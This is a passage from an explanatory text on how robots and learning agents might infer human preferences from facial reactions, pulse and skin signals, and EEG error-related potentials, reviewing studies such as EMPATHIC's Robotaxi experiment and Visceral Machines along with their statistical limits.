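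The experiment encouraged people to care and react. Observers first drove a taxi, so they understood the game. They then chose which taxi to hire, although the choice affected only its appearance. The taxi was designed to drive badly. After hitting anything, it randomly chose whether to pursue passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. It also had a 10 percent chance of choosing again at every step, so it might turn away from a passenger it had almost reached. The researchers told observers that they were recording reactions for research, but did not ask them to teach the taxi or be expressive.

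Before relying on a network, the six researchers tested whether they could interpret the faces themselves. They watched the observers alongside a version of the game that disguised the objects, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by reward. They scored each ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and guessing averages 0. Three kinds of object make three pairs, so a ranking with one pair in the wrong order scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

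Their average was 0.209, so they put about 60 percent of pairs in the right order. That could be luck (p = 0.078). One researcher reached 0.569, or 78 percent of pairs, which is very unlikely to be luck, while another scored −0.176. So the faces contained information about the rewards, but most of the researchers found little of it.

### From a face to a reward

The reaction mapping starts with OpenFace, software that measures head position and the activity of facial action units. These are small movements such as raising the inner eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the mouth. To detect nods and shakes, the researchers subtracted the head's average position and measured how quickly the remaining movement went back and forth. They then merged successive video frames, keeping the highest value of each measurement.

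The network receives 13 merged frames, starting with the frame in which the event happened, so it can classify an event only after a fixed delay. Its input does not include the game, so researchers can try it on other tasks. It outputs the probabilities that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. Its training data included only moments when one of these three kinds of event had happened, so it has no category for "nothing happened", and another part of the system has to pick out the events.

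During training, the network tries to minimise

loss = −log p(true reward) − 2 × log p(true sign) + gesture error.

The first term is large when the network gives the true reward a low probability. The second treats both penalties as one category, so confusing a parked car with a passenger raises the loss more than confusing it with a roadblock. Suppose the taxi hits a parked car and the network gives −5 a probability of 30 percent. If it gives 50 percent to −1 (the roadblock) and 20 percent to +6 (the passenger), the first two terms add up to 1.65. If it gives 20 percent to −1 and 50 percent to +6, they add up to 2.59.

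For the third term, two of the researchers marked by hand when observers smiled, pouted, frowned, raised their eyebrows, nodded, shook their heads or rolled their eyes. The network is trained to predict these marks as well as the reward, which helps it learn useful features from few examples.

The marks are also evidence against the fixed rule that smiles are good, because smiles were common but not strongly associated with either gains or losses. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods to follow gains, typically by about a second and a half. Reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked much alike.

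### From reactions to a reward function

A program that does not know the payoffs has six candidate reward functions, because there are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three objects. It needs to know how probable a reaction would be under each. The network gives the reverse, the probability of each reward r given a reaction x, but Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(x | r) = P(r | x) × P(x) / P(r).

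P(x) is the same for all six candidates. P(r) is how common each reward was in training, and the taxi's random choices should have made the three roughly equally common. Cui and colleagues can therefore use the network's output directly. If the taxi hits object q and the observer shows reaction x, the probability of each candidate m becomes

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(r = m(q) | x) × P(m),

where m(q) is the reward that candidate m assigns to that object.

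Suppose all six candidates start out equally likely and the taxi hits a roadblock. From the observer's face, the network assigns probabilities of 20 percent to +6, 50 percent to −1 and 30 percent to −5. The taxi then picks up a passenger, and the network's probabilities, in the same order, are 60, 25 and 15 percent. These probabilities are invented, and the table is calculated from them.

| Passenger, roadblock, parked car | After the roadblock | After the passenger as well |
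|---|---|---|
| +6, −1, −5 (true) | 25% | 42% |
| +6, −5, −1 | 15% | 25% |
| −1, +6, −5 | 10% | 7% |
| −5, +6, −1 | 10% | 4% |
| −1, −5, +6 | 15% | 11% |
| −5, −1, +6 | 25% | 11% |

After two uncertain readings, the program calculates a 68 percent probability that passengers are the best object. It repeats the calculation for each event, treating each reaction as independent evidence. So if an observer is annoyed about something else for a minute, her annoyance counts against everything the taxi hits in that minute.

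The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Cui and colleagues tried six sets on recorded data, and the program recovered the true ranking from four of them. The hardest starting point to correct was a 90 percent probability on the ranking that swaps the two penalties, which makes sense if people react similarly to both.

### Results with new sessions, new people and a new task

Cui and colleagues tested the mapping by holding back one of each observer's three sessions and having the network rank the objects from it. The network did better than guessing. The probability of doing at least this well by guessing alone was p = 0.0024 when training included the gesture marks and p = 0.0207 when it did not. These results show that the mapping works to some extent, but not how well, and the network had already trained on other sessions with the same people.

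A second test used ten new people and a taxi that updated its probabilities after each reaction during the session, then drove as if the most probable ranking were true. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi that moved at random. In seven, the most probable ranking at the end was one that leads to optimal behaviour, which a random choice among the six rankings would achieve about a third of the time. The taxi became nearly certain that passengers were best in only three sessions.

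Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran these sessions at home with friends, who were not paid and did not practise driving. The researchers suspect this made the results worse. Using friends could also have improved the results, if they were keener than strangers to see the taxi do well.

In the third test, 14 of the original observers watched a robot arm sort rubbish. They earned 2 dollars for each can it put in the recycling bin and lost 1 dollar for anything else. The arm's movements took much longer than the network's window, so the researchers averaged the network's score for "positive" over each whole run. When they also averaged across observers, the scores ranked eight runs with a tau of 0.70 (p = 0.034).

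That is a strong result for a new task, but it pools the faces of up to 14 people, and a household robot may have only one person to watch. The scores ranged only from 0.045 to 0.163. Read as probabilities, they would mean that every run had probably gone badly, so the mapping could be used to compare runs but not to judge whether any of them was good. Cui and colleagues tested the mapping on new people and on a new task, but never on both at once. They also warn that a mapping may work badly for groups that are rare in its training data, which here came mostly from students aged about 20.

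### A frown that arrives late

Suppose a household robot takes a half-full glass from the table, starts wiping up crumbs a second later, and the woman sitting there frowns a second after that. A learner that attributes each reaction to the latest action will conclude that she dislikes wiping. Dividing the blame among recent actions by reaction time, as TAMER does with key presses, can be more accurate. If a frown is twice as likely to come two seconds after its cause as one second after, and both actions are otherwise equally likely causes, this method assigns two-thirds of the blame to taking the glass and one-third to wiping.

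The learner still wrongly blames the wiping. This will do little harm if the robot often wipes without taking a glass and without anyone frowning. But if it always wipes just after taking a glass, no number of frowns can show which of the two she dislikes.

EMPATHIC uses the same length of video after every event and does not divide a reaction among several events, so it relies on the events being far enough apart. This often worked in Robotaxi, where most steps earned nothing. Cui and colleagues also trained networks to predict quantities that have a value at every step, such as the taxi's expected earnings after each move, or how much worse the move was than the best one available. These networks memorised their training data and did no better on new data than guessing the average. The researchers suspect this happened because neighbouring steps have nearly identical video but different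 labels.

Reactions that come before the event they are about cause a different error. An observer may frown just after the taxi picks up a passenger because it is now heading for a parked car. The frown falls in the time window for the pickup, so the network learns it as a reaction to earning 6 dollars. The window for the crash starts when the taxi hits the car, so it leaves out the earlier frown. A robot that moves around someone all day would produce many such overlaps.

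Even a perfect method of matching reactions to the actions that caused them would cover only a few seconds. The taxi's moves had no large long-term consequences, so the network could not learn how people's faces look when something is unpleasant now but will benefit them later. Such a mapping provides no basis for interpreting a frown at a medicine reminder.

### What payment leaves out

When people are paid based on what happens in a task, each event's value in money is known, but they may react to something else about the event. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people played a video game with a clear goal alongside an automated partner. How helpful they found the partner was more strongly related to how annoying it seemed than to how many points it scored for them. A player might scowl when the partner scores by barging into her half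 of the screen, even though the event would be labeled good based on its payoff. Robotaxi's observers could only watch, so the taxi had fewer ways to annoy them.

Payment also doesn't determine what observers expect. An observer who is sure the taxi will reach a passenger may look annoyed when it turns away, even though she has lost no money. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping does not model such expectations.

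It is also unclear whether people react to losing a drink as they do to losing a dollar. The sorting test cannot settle this, because its observers also earned money. To find out, researchers would have to record people who care about a task for their own reasons and ask them what they thought of it.

### People with something else to do

Cui and colleagues' paid observers sat in an isolated room with nothing to do except watch. Researchers at Yale University have since recorded people taking part in tasks with robots. In *REACT* (2024), Candon, Georgiou and colleagues released two datasets containing participants' facial reactions and their own evaluations. In one, 72 people played Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot and pressed keys to give it feedback. In the other, 40 people posed for a robot photographer, which told jokes, moved around and sometimes turned its camera away from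 them.

People's faces became less expressive over time. The decline across the photographer's 24 actions was statistically significant but slight. When the robot in the video game came to the players' side of the screen, their faces were more active in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. Part of that difference may be due to the robot's behavior, because in the last two games it came over only after finishing its own side. But if people react less as they get used to a robot, a mapping trained on their first few minutes could classify resignation as approval.

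In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023), people photographed by the robot watched videos of their own sessions and rated each of its actions from 1 to 7 for skill, social appropriateness and entertainment. The sum of these ratings for each photograph correlated at between 0.63 and 0.68 with an overall rating of the robot's performance. This gives some support for treating the ratings as rewards that add up, although the researchers noticed that actions just before the photograph sometimes mattered more.

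The researchers then trained a network to predict the ratings and tested it on people who were not in the training data. Its predictions for skill were off by 1.16 points on average, significantly less than if it had always guessed the average rating. Its predictions for social appropriateness and entertainment were not significantly better than that guess. The skill result is still weak evidence about faces, because the network also received the type of action. People would presumably rate a photographer lower for turning away from them than for centring their face, and a network could learn that from the type of action alone.

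Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, compared how well facial expressions and spatial information predict people's ratings of a robot. Sixty people followed a robot through a virtual-reality warehouse with other pedestrians. The robot sometimes spun on the spot or went the wrong way, and the simulation paused at intervals for participants to rate its competence, how surprising it was and how clear its intentions were. Facial expressions alone helped predict these ratings, but information about where everyone was and how they were moving was critical.

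The models' F1 score on new people more than doubled when the task was to distinguish two levels of performance instead of five. A high F1 score means that a model finds most cases of a category and raises few false alarms. Some of the improvement is expected because guessing also succeeds more often with two options than with five. Still, a reliable signal of good or bad could be very useful to a learner. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) also found that nonverbal signals can help predict which behaviour players prefer.

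Reactions may be most useful for complaints too small to report. Candon gives the example of someone who likes to put pepperoni on a pizza before the cheese. If a robot hands her the cheese first, she may not think the mistake is worth pressing the "bad job" button, but she may roll her eyes and put the cheese aside. A later model in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) combines button presses with physical actions such as putting the ingredient aside, but does not use the eye-roll.

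### Detecting a robot's mistakes

Some studies try only to recognise from people's faces that a robot has made a mistake, not to work out what those people wanted it to do. As in Robotaxi, researchers usually label the recordings of people's faces by what happened in the task, but they do not pay participants according to the result.

Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, showed people 30 short videos, 20 of which contained a human or robot failure. They recorded faces with a webcam and two infrared cameras worn around the neck, and kept the data from 25 people. The best model used the neck cameras. When tested on people who weren't in its training data, it correctly classified whether they were reacting to a failure in 65.8 percent of moments. Always answering "no failure" would have been right in about 58 percent, the share of moments that were neutral. Facial measurements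 from the webcam gave 60.6 percent.

When the researchers trained a model on 5 percent of one person's data and tested it on the rest, accuracy rose to 84.7 percent. This suggests that people react differently from one another and that a robot could quickly learn how one person reacts. But the 5 percent was a random sample of the same session, so the model had probably seen moments very close to the ones in the test. It may partly have learned how that person looked during a particular video, which would not help with a new mistake.

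*Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025) raises a similar doubt. The researchers recorded 26 people, each in conversation with a robot that failed three times, and report 93.5 percent accuracy within individuals. They labelled everything before the first failure as "no error" and everything after it as "error", then split the data at random. A model could therefore do well by detecting anything that changed during the conversation, such as the person's posture. When they trained on reactions to the first failure and tested on later ones, accuracy fell to 74 percent, and they did not test on new people.

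Results are much weaker for people who weren't in the training data. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023) reports high performance for a network that detects failures from webcam videos of people's reactions. In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on 36 of the dataset's 45 people and tested it on the other nine. Its accuracy, averaged over videos with and without a failure, was 50.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

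The same competition included a dataset in which 29 people watched the start of an action and predicted whether it would end well. The labels were the viewers' own predictions, so the task was to infer what each viewer expected. Given one clip from someone who expected a bad ending and one from someone who expected a good one, the organisers' baseline network gave the first a higher score for "bad" 56 percent of the time. Three teams entered valid models, and each beat the baseline network on at least one task. A year earlier, two teams had beaten the baseline at detecting errors in conversations with robots, according to *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025).

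A signal this unreliable can still be useful if the robot asks before acting on it. The robot arm in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) does this. Its program looks for facial changes that could be reactions to an error. If it finds them in more than half of a four-second window, and the arm has moved within the last three seconds, the robot pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" It also asks when the person says something that might be a reaction to a mistake.

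In a study with 28 people, this robot detected errors faster than one that waited for people to report them, and people rated it more favourably. It also listened for spoken reactions, so the comparison does not show how much the faces contributed. The facial model learned from recordings of an assembly task, which the same researchers describe in *On Using Social Signals to Enable Flexible Error-Aware HRI* (2023), but the robot could also detect errors while packing boxes. If the person answers that nothing is wrong, the robot becomes less sensitive to her face for a while. If she was only frowning at a crossword, she has to answer a question, but the robot does not conclude that it should have left her glass alone.

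## Pulse and skin signals as measures of arousal

People can hide a frown out of politeness, but they have little control over their pulse or the sweat on their palms. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot that guides older people as they walk, calls heart and skin recordings more objective for this reason. But these recordings mainly measure arousal, so a robot can infer from a racing pulse that a person is reacting to something, but not whether she likes it.

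### How the body prepares for action

The autonomic nervous system regulates the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch conserves energy. According to *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults*, the sympathetic branch is especially active in fear, anxiety and anger, and the parasympathetic branch dominates in sadness as well as relief and contentment.

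When sympathetic activity rises, the heart beats faster, the blood vessels in the fingers narrow and the palms sweat. An optical sensor on a finger or wrist shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which depends on how much blood is there. Each heartbeat produces a peak in the signal. The time between peaks gives the heart rate, and their height gives the pulse amplitude, which shrinks as the vessels narrow.

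The time between beats also varies. A common measure of this heart rate variability is the square root of the average squared difference between successive gaps. For gaps of 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, the differences are 50 and −60, so the variability is √((50² + 60²)/2), or about 55 milliseconds. Variability tends to fall under stress, but its quick component mostly reflects the parasympathetic branch. *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence* warns that either branch can act without the other, so researchers can't reliably infer the activity of one from the other.

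Researchers measure sweating by passing a tiny current between two electrodes on the skin, which conducts better when damp. They usually split the recording into a slowly changing level and brief peaks, as Em and Teoh (2026) do in *Driving-Context Classification from Wearable Physiological and Motion Signals During Real-World Driving*. The peaks are easier to match to particular events.

### The missing sign

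In the experiment in *Multilevel analysis of facial expressions of emotion and script*, anger, fear, surprise and happiness raised people's heart rates compared with sadness, disgust and neutral material. *Effectiveness of the level of personal relevance of visual autobiographical stimuli* notes that heart rate also rises with mental effort and sexual arousal. It describes skin conductance as a good measure of arousal, whether the cause is pleasant or unpleasant.

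Some evidence suggests that heart rate differs between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate*, found that people's hearts beat more slowly during amusing films than during frightening, infuriating or neutral ones. But heart rate did not differ significantly between the frightening and neutral films, and happiness had raised heart rate in the other experiment, so a robot could not have used the same rule to interpret heart rate in both experiments.

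Anger has a more consistent effect. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* cites a review of 134 studies in which anger generally raised heart rate and lowered its variability. This finding is much more useful for predicting an angry person's pulse than for inferring anger from a pulse, because fear and climbing stairs can have the same effects. A later meta-analysis, cited in *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, did not confirm that each emotion has its own bodily pattern.

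Suppose a robot brings its owner a birthday cake and considers it equally likely that she is delighted, dreads the party or doesn't care. Her skin conductance has a 60 percent chance of jumping if she is delighted or dreads the party, and a 10 percent chance if she doesn't care. After a jump, the probabilities are 46 percent for delight, 46 percent for dread and 8 percent for indifference. The robot has learned that the cake probably matters to her, but delight and dread are still equally likely, so it has no more reason than before to bring another.

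### Visceral Machines

In driving, most things that make the pulse jump are bad, so a designer can treat arousal as a negative signal. McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used this idea in *Visceral Machines* to train a simulated car. They recruited four licensed drivers, two men and two women in their thirties, who each spent about 20 minutes looking for the exit of a virtual maze. A sensor on one index finger recorded the pulse. They scaled each driver's pulse amplitude from 0 to 1, where a low value suggests stress.

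They then trained a neural network to predict the amplitude from the driver's view of the maze. They used the first three-quarters of each recording for training and the rest for testing. The errors below are root mean square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight. The last column is estimated from the other figures, assuming that the random guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Driver | Stress the driver reported | Network's error | Error of random guesses | Estimated error of always guessing 0.5 |
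|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lot | 0.189 | 0.339 | 0.18 |
| 2 | A lot | 0.100 | 0.370 | 0.23 |
| 3 | A little | 0.102 | 0.336 | 0.17 |
| 4 | A little | 0.116 | 0.310 | 0.11 |
| All four | | 0.115 | 0.325 | 0.15 |

The network easily beat random guesses, but for drivers 1 and 4 it probably did no better than always guessing 0.5. McDuff and Kapoor used driver 1's network to train the car, although they report similar results with the others. The network did give low values to scenes where they make sense, such as tight turns and nearby walls.

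The car's reward at each step was

λ × r + (1 − λ) × r̃,

where r is the task reward, r̃ is the predicted pulse amplitude and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that driving fast through a narrow gap earns a task reward of 0.8 with a predicted amplitude of 0.3, and that slowing down earns 0.5 with an amplitude of 0.6. At λ = 0.25, going fast is worth 0.2 + 0.225 = 0.425 and slowing down is worth 0.125 + 0.45 = 0.575, so the car slows down. At any λ above 0.5, it goes fast.

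McDuff and Kapoor tried three tasks. In the first, r was the car's speed, and in the second, its distance from the start. In the third, the car earned 10 points for reaching a goal and nothing before that. In every task, a collision cost 10 points and ended the attempt. The researchers averaged ten training runs for each value of λ.

On all three tasks, the car learned faster with a suitable mixture than with either the task reward (λ = 1) or the predicted pulse (λ = 0) alone. The best λ varied by task but was generally around 0.25. The car stayed safe by hardly moving when trained on the predicted pulse alone, and it needed more training when λ was high. On all three tasks, attempts also lasted longer before a collision when the predicted pulse was added to the task reward. On the distance task, attempts did not get longer as training went on, because the car drove faster as well as further.

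Part of this benefit may have been unrelated to stress. The predicted amplitude is never negative, so the car received some reward at every step until it crashed, and this alone could teach it to avoid walls. A comparison by McDuff and Kapoor partly rules out this explanation. They replaced the predicted amplitude with 1 − exp(−distance to the wall), which is also never negative. The car did better on the speed task with the predicted amplitude, so the network probably captured more about danger than the distance to the nearest wall.

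### Why an early warning helps

If a car learning to drive is penalized only when it crashes on its hundredth step, the learning algorithm has to determine which of the hundred moves caused the crash. A driver's pulse can react sooner. In one of the recordings, pulse amplitude began to shrink before the driver hit a wall while swerving around another obstacle. If a reward based on the pulse starts to fall at step 95, when the car turns in too sharply, the mistake is much easier to identify.

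The predicted pulse also falls in near misses, which incur no collision penalty. This extra information is most valuable when task rewards are rare. On the goal task, a car that has not yet found the goal can learn only where it crashed from the task reward.

In another test, McDuff and Kapoor set λ to 1 − 1/N on the Nth attempt, so the predicted pulse made up the whole reward on the first attempt and a tenth of it on the tenth. The car quickly learned not to crash, and its attempts at the speed task lasted longer than with λ fixed at 0.25. This suggests that the predicted pulse was most useful early in training and didn't have to define the car's ultimate goal.

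### When people want excitement

A calm player may not be getting what they want from a game. *Effects of task difficulty and music expertise in virtual reality* (2025) describes a rhythm game in which 18 of 32 players enjoyed the hard level most and only 4 preferred the easy one. Some said they liked having to concentrate. The number of brief skin responses differed between levels, although an overall test of the skin measures was not statistically significant. A game rewarded for keeping players calm would probably give most of these people a level they enjoyed less.

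Other designers treat low arousal as bad. *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality* (2026) describes a game that adds enemies when a player's skin conductance suggests that arousal is falling. In a test, 90 percent of players noticed the number of enemies changing, but this doesn't show that they liked it. The cycling games in *At the Speed of the Heart* (2025) steer riders towards a target range of heart rates, so they treat a heart rate above or below that range as bad. In each case, the designer decided what to aim for before the sensor recorded anything.

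### Letting players supply the sign

Researchers can also learn the sign from people's own answers. Yannakakis (2009), in *Preference Learning for Affective Modeling*, calls one such method comparative affect analysis. A person tries two versions of a game while sensors record her physiological signals. She then says which was more fun, that both were equally fun, or that neither was fun. Yannakakis prefers this to asking for ratings because it assumes less about what each person means by "fun".

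A model then learns a function e that scores each version from the bodily signals, so that the version the person chose gets the higher score. One measure of how well the function fits a pair is

fit = 1 / (1 + exp(−ε × (e(chosen) − e(other)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with ε in place of β. Yannakakis sets ε to 30 if the function ranks the pair correctly and to 5 if it does not. A correct ranking by a margin of 0.1 gets a fit of 0.95, and a wrong ranking by the same margin gets 0.38. Widening the margin on a correct pair adds almost nothing to the fit, so the model improves mainly by correcting wrong rankings.

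*Entertainment Modeling in Physical Play Through Physiology Beyond Heart-Rate* (Yannakakis and Hallam, 2007) used pairs like these with 72 children aged 8 to 10. The children stamped on lights, or "bugs", that appeared on a floor of 36 tiles. They played two versions of the game for 90 seconds each, then said which was more fun. The versions differed in how fast the bugs were and how unpredictably they appeared.

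In 61 percent of pairs, the children chose the version in which their average heart rate was higher. They also tended to choose the version in which their heart rate showed less rapid variability, which decreases under mental or emotional stress. A reward function that favored calm would therefore penalize the heart signals associated with the children's choices. No measure of skin conductance was significantly related to their choices.

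*Game Adaptivity Impact on Affective Physical Interaction* (Yannakakis, 2009) reports that a neural network combining average heart rate with two measures of heart rate variability predicted 80 percent of children's choices in pairs left out of training. The best single measure predicted 67 percent. The 80 percent figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers selected the measures that did best on those same pairs. In a new test, 24 other children compared the standard game with one that adjusted itself as they played. They expressed a clear preference in 30 comparisons, and the network's scores correlated with those choices at 0.73. Judging by the paper's other figures, the network seems to have predicted 22 of the 30 correctly.

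The game adjusted itself to how each child played, and the network did not control it. Children chose the adjusting version 18 times and the standard one 12 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

Heart rate may have predicted fun because children run around more when they enjoy a game, in which case a step counter might have predicted it equally well. In an early attempt to check, Yannakakis and Hallam had children run around a small space for 90 seconds. This was a poor comparison because running produced a higher and much steadier heart rate than playing. Yannakakis, Hallam and Lund (2007), in *Entertainment capture through heart rate activity in physical interactive playgrounds*, therefore added an activity in which children moved much as they did in the game, but which was not meant to be fun. Their best network, which used only heart rate, correctly predicted 64 percent of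 preferences in new data. That is better than chance, but it indicates that factors besides exertion contribute only modestly to the link between heart rate and fun.

Comparative affect analysis doesn't assume that stress is bad, but it needs explicit comparisons before it can use the sensor data. Whether it learns a positive or negative link between arousal and preference may also depend on the activity, so the result may apply only to similar activities. A child whose heart races while she chases lights is probably having fun, but a network trained on that game would be unreliable for interpreting her racing heart at the dentist.

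### Adapting robots, cars and games

Factories are a better place to reward calm, because few people want an assembly robot to excite them. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) describes robots that adjusted their speed to a worker's pace and to stress measured from heart activity. These robots maintained productivity, and workers were less stressed than with robots that did not adjust to their stress.

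A robot that makes people move has to separate the effects of effort from those of stress. In the walking guide study, researchers measured each person's rate of skin responses while walking without the robot and subtracted it from the rate with the robot. If someone has three responses a minute alone and five with the robot, the robot accounts for two. The subtraction removes the effect of walking but doesn't show whether the remaining arousal is pleasant or unpleasant, so the person may be nervous about the robot or pleased to have company.

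Many demonstrations also do not show real adaptation. *OpenZilo* (2026), which presents a smart ring for controlling robots, cites one in which a robot responded to recorded signals played back at normal speed. The robot's actions could not change the person's pulse, so the experiment could not show whether its responses helped. The ring's own test of health alerts used simulated alerts.

In cars, researchers have mostly tried to recognise the driver's state without changing how the car drives. *A Comprehensive Review of Unobtrusive Biosensing in Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) lists accuracies of 75 to 98 percent for detecting stress. These figures can mislead if a model is tested on people whose data was also used to train it. Em and Teoh had 11 drivers wear wristbands on rural, urban and motorway routes, and trained a program to identify the type of route. It was right 90.6 percent of the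 time when the training data included other minutes from the same drivers, and 34.9 percent of the time when the drivers were not in the training data. Simple guessing rules were right 27 to 33 percent of the time.

*Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan et al., 2026) argues for a separate model for each driver. The researchers recorded four men supervising a partly automated car on public motorways and classified their awareness into four levels. Personal models were right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for models trained on several drivers. But the researchers randomly split overlapping 30-second examples between the training and test sets, so the test set contained near copies of the training data.

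Even a personal model may need to change during a journey. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), passengers on a riskier automated ride at first had heart rates of 88 to 91 beats a minute, compared with 84 to 86 on a safer one. On a long, straight stretch of busy road, the passengers on the riskier ride had the lower heart rates, perhaps because they had come to trust the car. A system that treated a low heart rate as a sign of approval would have scored the riskier ride higher on that stretch.

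Szczepaniak, Harvey and Deligianni (2025), in *Your Eyes Controlled the Game*, used a model to adapt a game while new people played it. Players in virtual reality destroyed coloured cubes, and in some rounds also added up numbers they heard. The model, trained on more than 70 people, used eye movements, pulse and skin conductance to classify each minute as too easy, just right or too difficult. It was right 52.3 percent of the time on people left out of training, and 36.7 percent of the time when it ran live with 51 new players. The players called about 57 percent of levels "just right", so a program that always gave that answer would have agreed with them more often. The researchers had deliberately made the model more sensitive to the two extremes, which somewhat lowered its overall accuracy. Its seven most influential measures all came from the eyes, and a pulse measure ranked eighth.

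In the rounds with sums, the model ended up giving players a new cube of each colour every 1.73 seconds on average, compared with 1.98 seconds when players set the difficulty themselves. Difficulty-weighted scores did not differ significantly between the two. Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that people underestimate what they can handle. But the model tended to classify levels as too easy when players thought they were just right, and that bias would raise the difficulty above the level any player had chosen. A player who wants to train her attention might welcome the harder game, but for someone playing for fun, the level she chose already shows that she wanted an easier one.

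## Brain signals that mark a perceived error

A racing pulse does not show whether a person liked what just happened. One brain signal looks more useful because it tends to appear when a person notices that something has gone wrong. If a household robot reaches for the wrong glass, electrodes on a woman's head could pick up her response within half a second, possibly before she frowns.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) uses electrodes to record the changing voltage at the scalp. One brain cell's activity is too weak to measure there, but when many cells that point the same way are active together, their voltages add up to a few millionths of a volt. An error-related potential is a brief change in this voltage after a person notices an error. It probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes.

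The timing of the brain's response depends on who made the mistake. *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* puts the first dip in voltage at about 80 milliseconds after a person presses a wrong button, and at about 250 milliseconds after feedback that shows she was wrong. Watching someone else's mistake produces a response like the one to feedback. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews a decade of research on using these signals with machines. When researchers average many responses to a machine's wrong moves and subtract the average response to its right ones, the difference in voltage typically rises at about 200 milliseconds, falls at about 250 and rises further at about 320.

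### Detecting an error from one response

Averaging hides how noisy each response is. Blinks, tense muscles and the brain's other activity can easily obscure a change of a few millionths of a volt. A robot cannot repeat a mistake a hundred times to get a clean average, so it needs a classifier that works on a single response. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) built one in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*.

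1. It removes very slow and very fast changes in voltage, keeping those between 0.5 and 40 cycles per second.
2. It cuts out the 800 milliseconds after each of the machine's actions and measures them against the 200 milliseconds before.
3. It combines the electrodes, giving most weight to the combinations in which responses to right and wrong actions differ most.
4. A regression turns the result into a score, and a score above some threshold counts as an error.

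To train the classifier, researchers show people a machine making moves that the researchers already know to be right or wrong. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that such classifiers are typically right about 80 percent of the time and still worked several months after training. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, found 13 studies of people working with robots, in which average accuracy ranged from 54 to 87.2 percent. All 13 took place in laboratories.

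### What the observer has to believe

A person can notice an error only if she has some idea of the right action. Suppose a robot carries a tray the long way round the kitchen because the floor by the sink is wet. If a woman at the table doesn't know the floor is wet, the detour may well look like a mistake to her, and her brain may respond as it would to an error. If the robot pours her tea into a cup that recently held paint thinner and she doesn't know it, her brain won't respond.

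Chavarriaga and colleagues describe growing evidence that the signal appears when an outcome differs from the expected one, much as momentary happiness follows the reward prediction error. Both are therefore limited as evidence of what people want, because they depend on what people expected. A person can also recognise an error in a task she doesn't care about, or one she welcomes. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, might be delighted by its blunder while still registering it as an error.

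The signal also gives little idea of how much an error matters, such as whether someone put a fork on the wrong side of the plate or spilled soup on a laptop. Some evidence suggests that the response to people's own errors is larger when the error matters more. Xu and colleagues found that their classifier detected 77 percent of errors in which a game character moved to a wrong square, but only 72 percent of those in which it wrongly stayed still. They take this as evidence that some errors matter more to people than others. But the difference could also arise because a character that moves the wrong way is easier to see than one that fails to move.

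Several things besides how much a person minds an error change the size of the response. It is larger when errors are rare, but rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the response still appears when 40 or 50 percent of moves are wrong. It tends to be smaller when people merely watch a machine than when they control it. In studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, it also shrank when people did mental arithmetic at the same time or became bored. A robot therefore shouldn't assume from a weak response that the person minds the error only slightly, since they may just be distracted.

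### When most detections are false

Suppose 10 percent of a robot's actions are wrong, and a classifier detects 75 percent of the wrong actions but also reports an error after 25 percent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 actions, it would report an error after 75 of the 100 wrong ones and 225 of the 900 right ones, so only a quarter of its 300 reports would be correct. These detection rates are close to what Xu and colleagues measured in a maze game, where a classifier correctly identified about 73 percent of wrong moves and 70 percent of right ones on average across 12 people.

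The classifier is right 75 percent of the time, whereas a program that never reported an error would be right 90 percent. The classifier is still useful, because the probability of an error rises from 10 to 25 percent when it detects one and falls to under 4 percent when it doesn't. If the robot could repeat the action in the same situation, and the classifier's mistakes were independent, two detections would raise the probability to 50 percent and three would raise it to 75 percent.

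This problem would be worse at home than laboratory results suggest. Achanccaray and colleagues found that most experimenters programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20 to 35 percent of trials. If 30 percent of the robot's actions were wrong, 56 percent of the same classifier's detections would be true errors. If only 2 percent were wrong, 6 percent of detections would be true errors. Each detection therefore becomes less reliable as the robot improves, unless the stronger brain response to rare errors makes up for it.

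### Turning a detection into a reward

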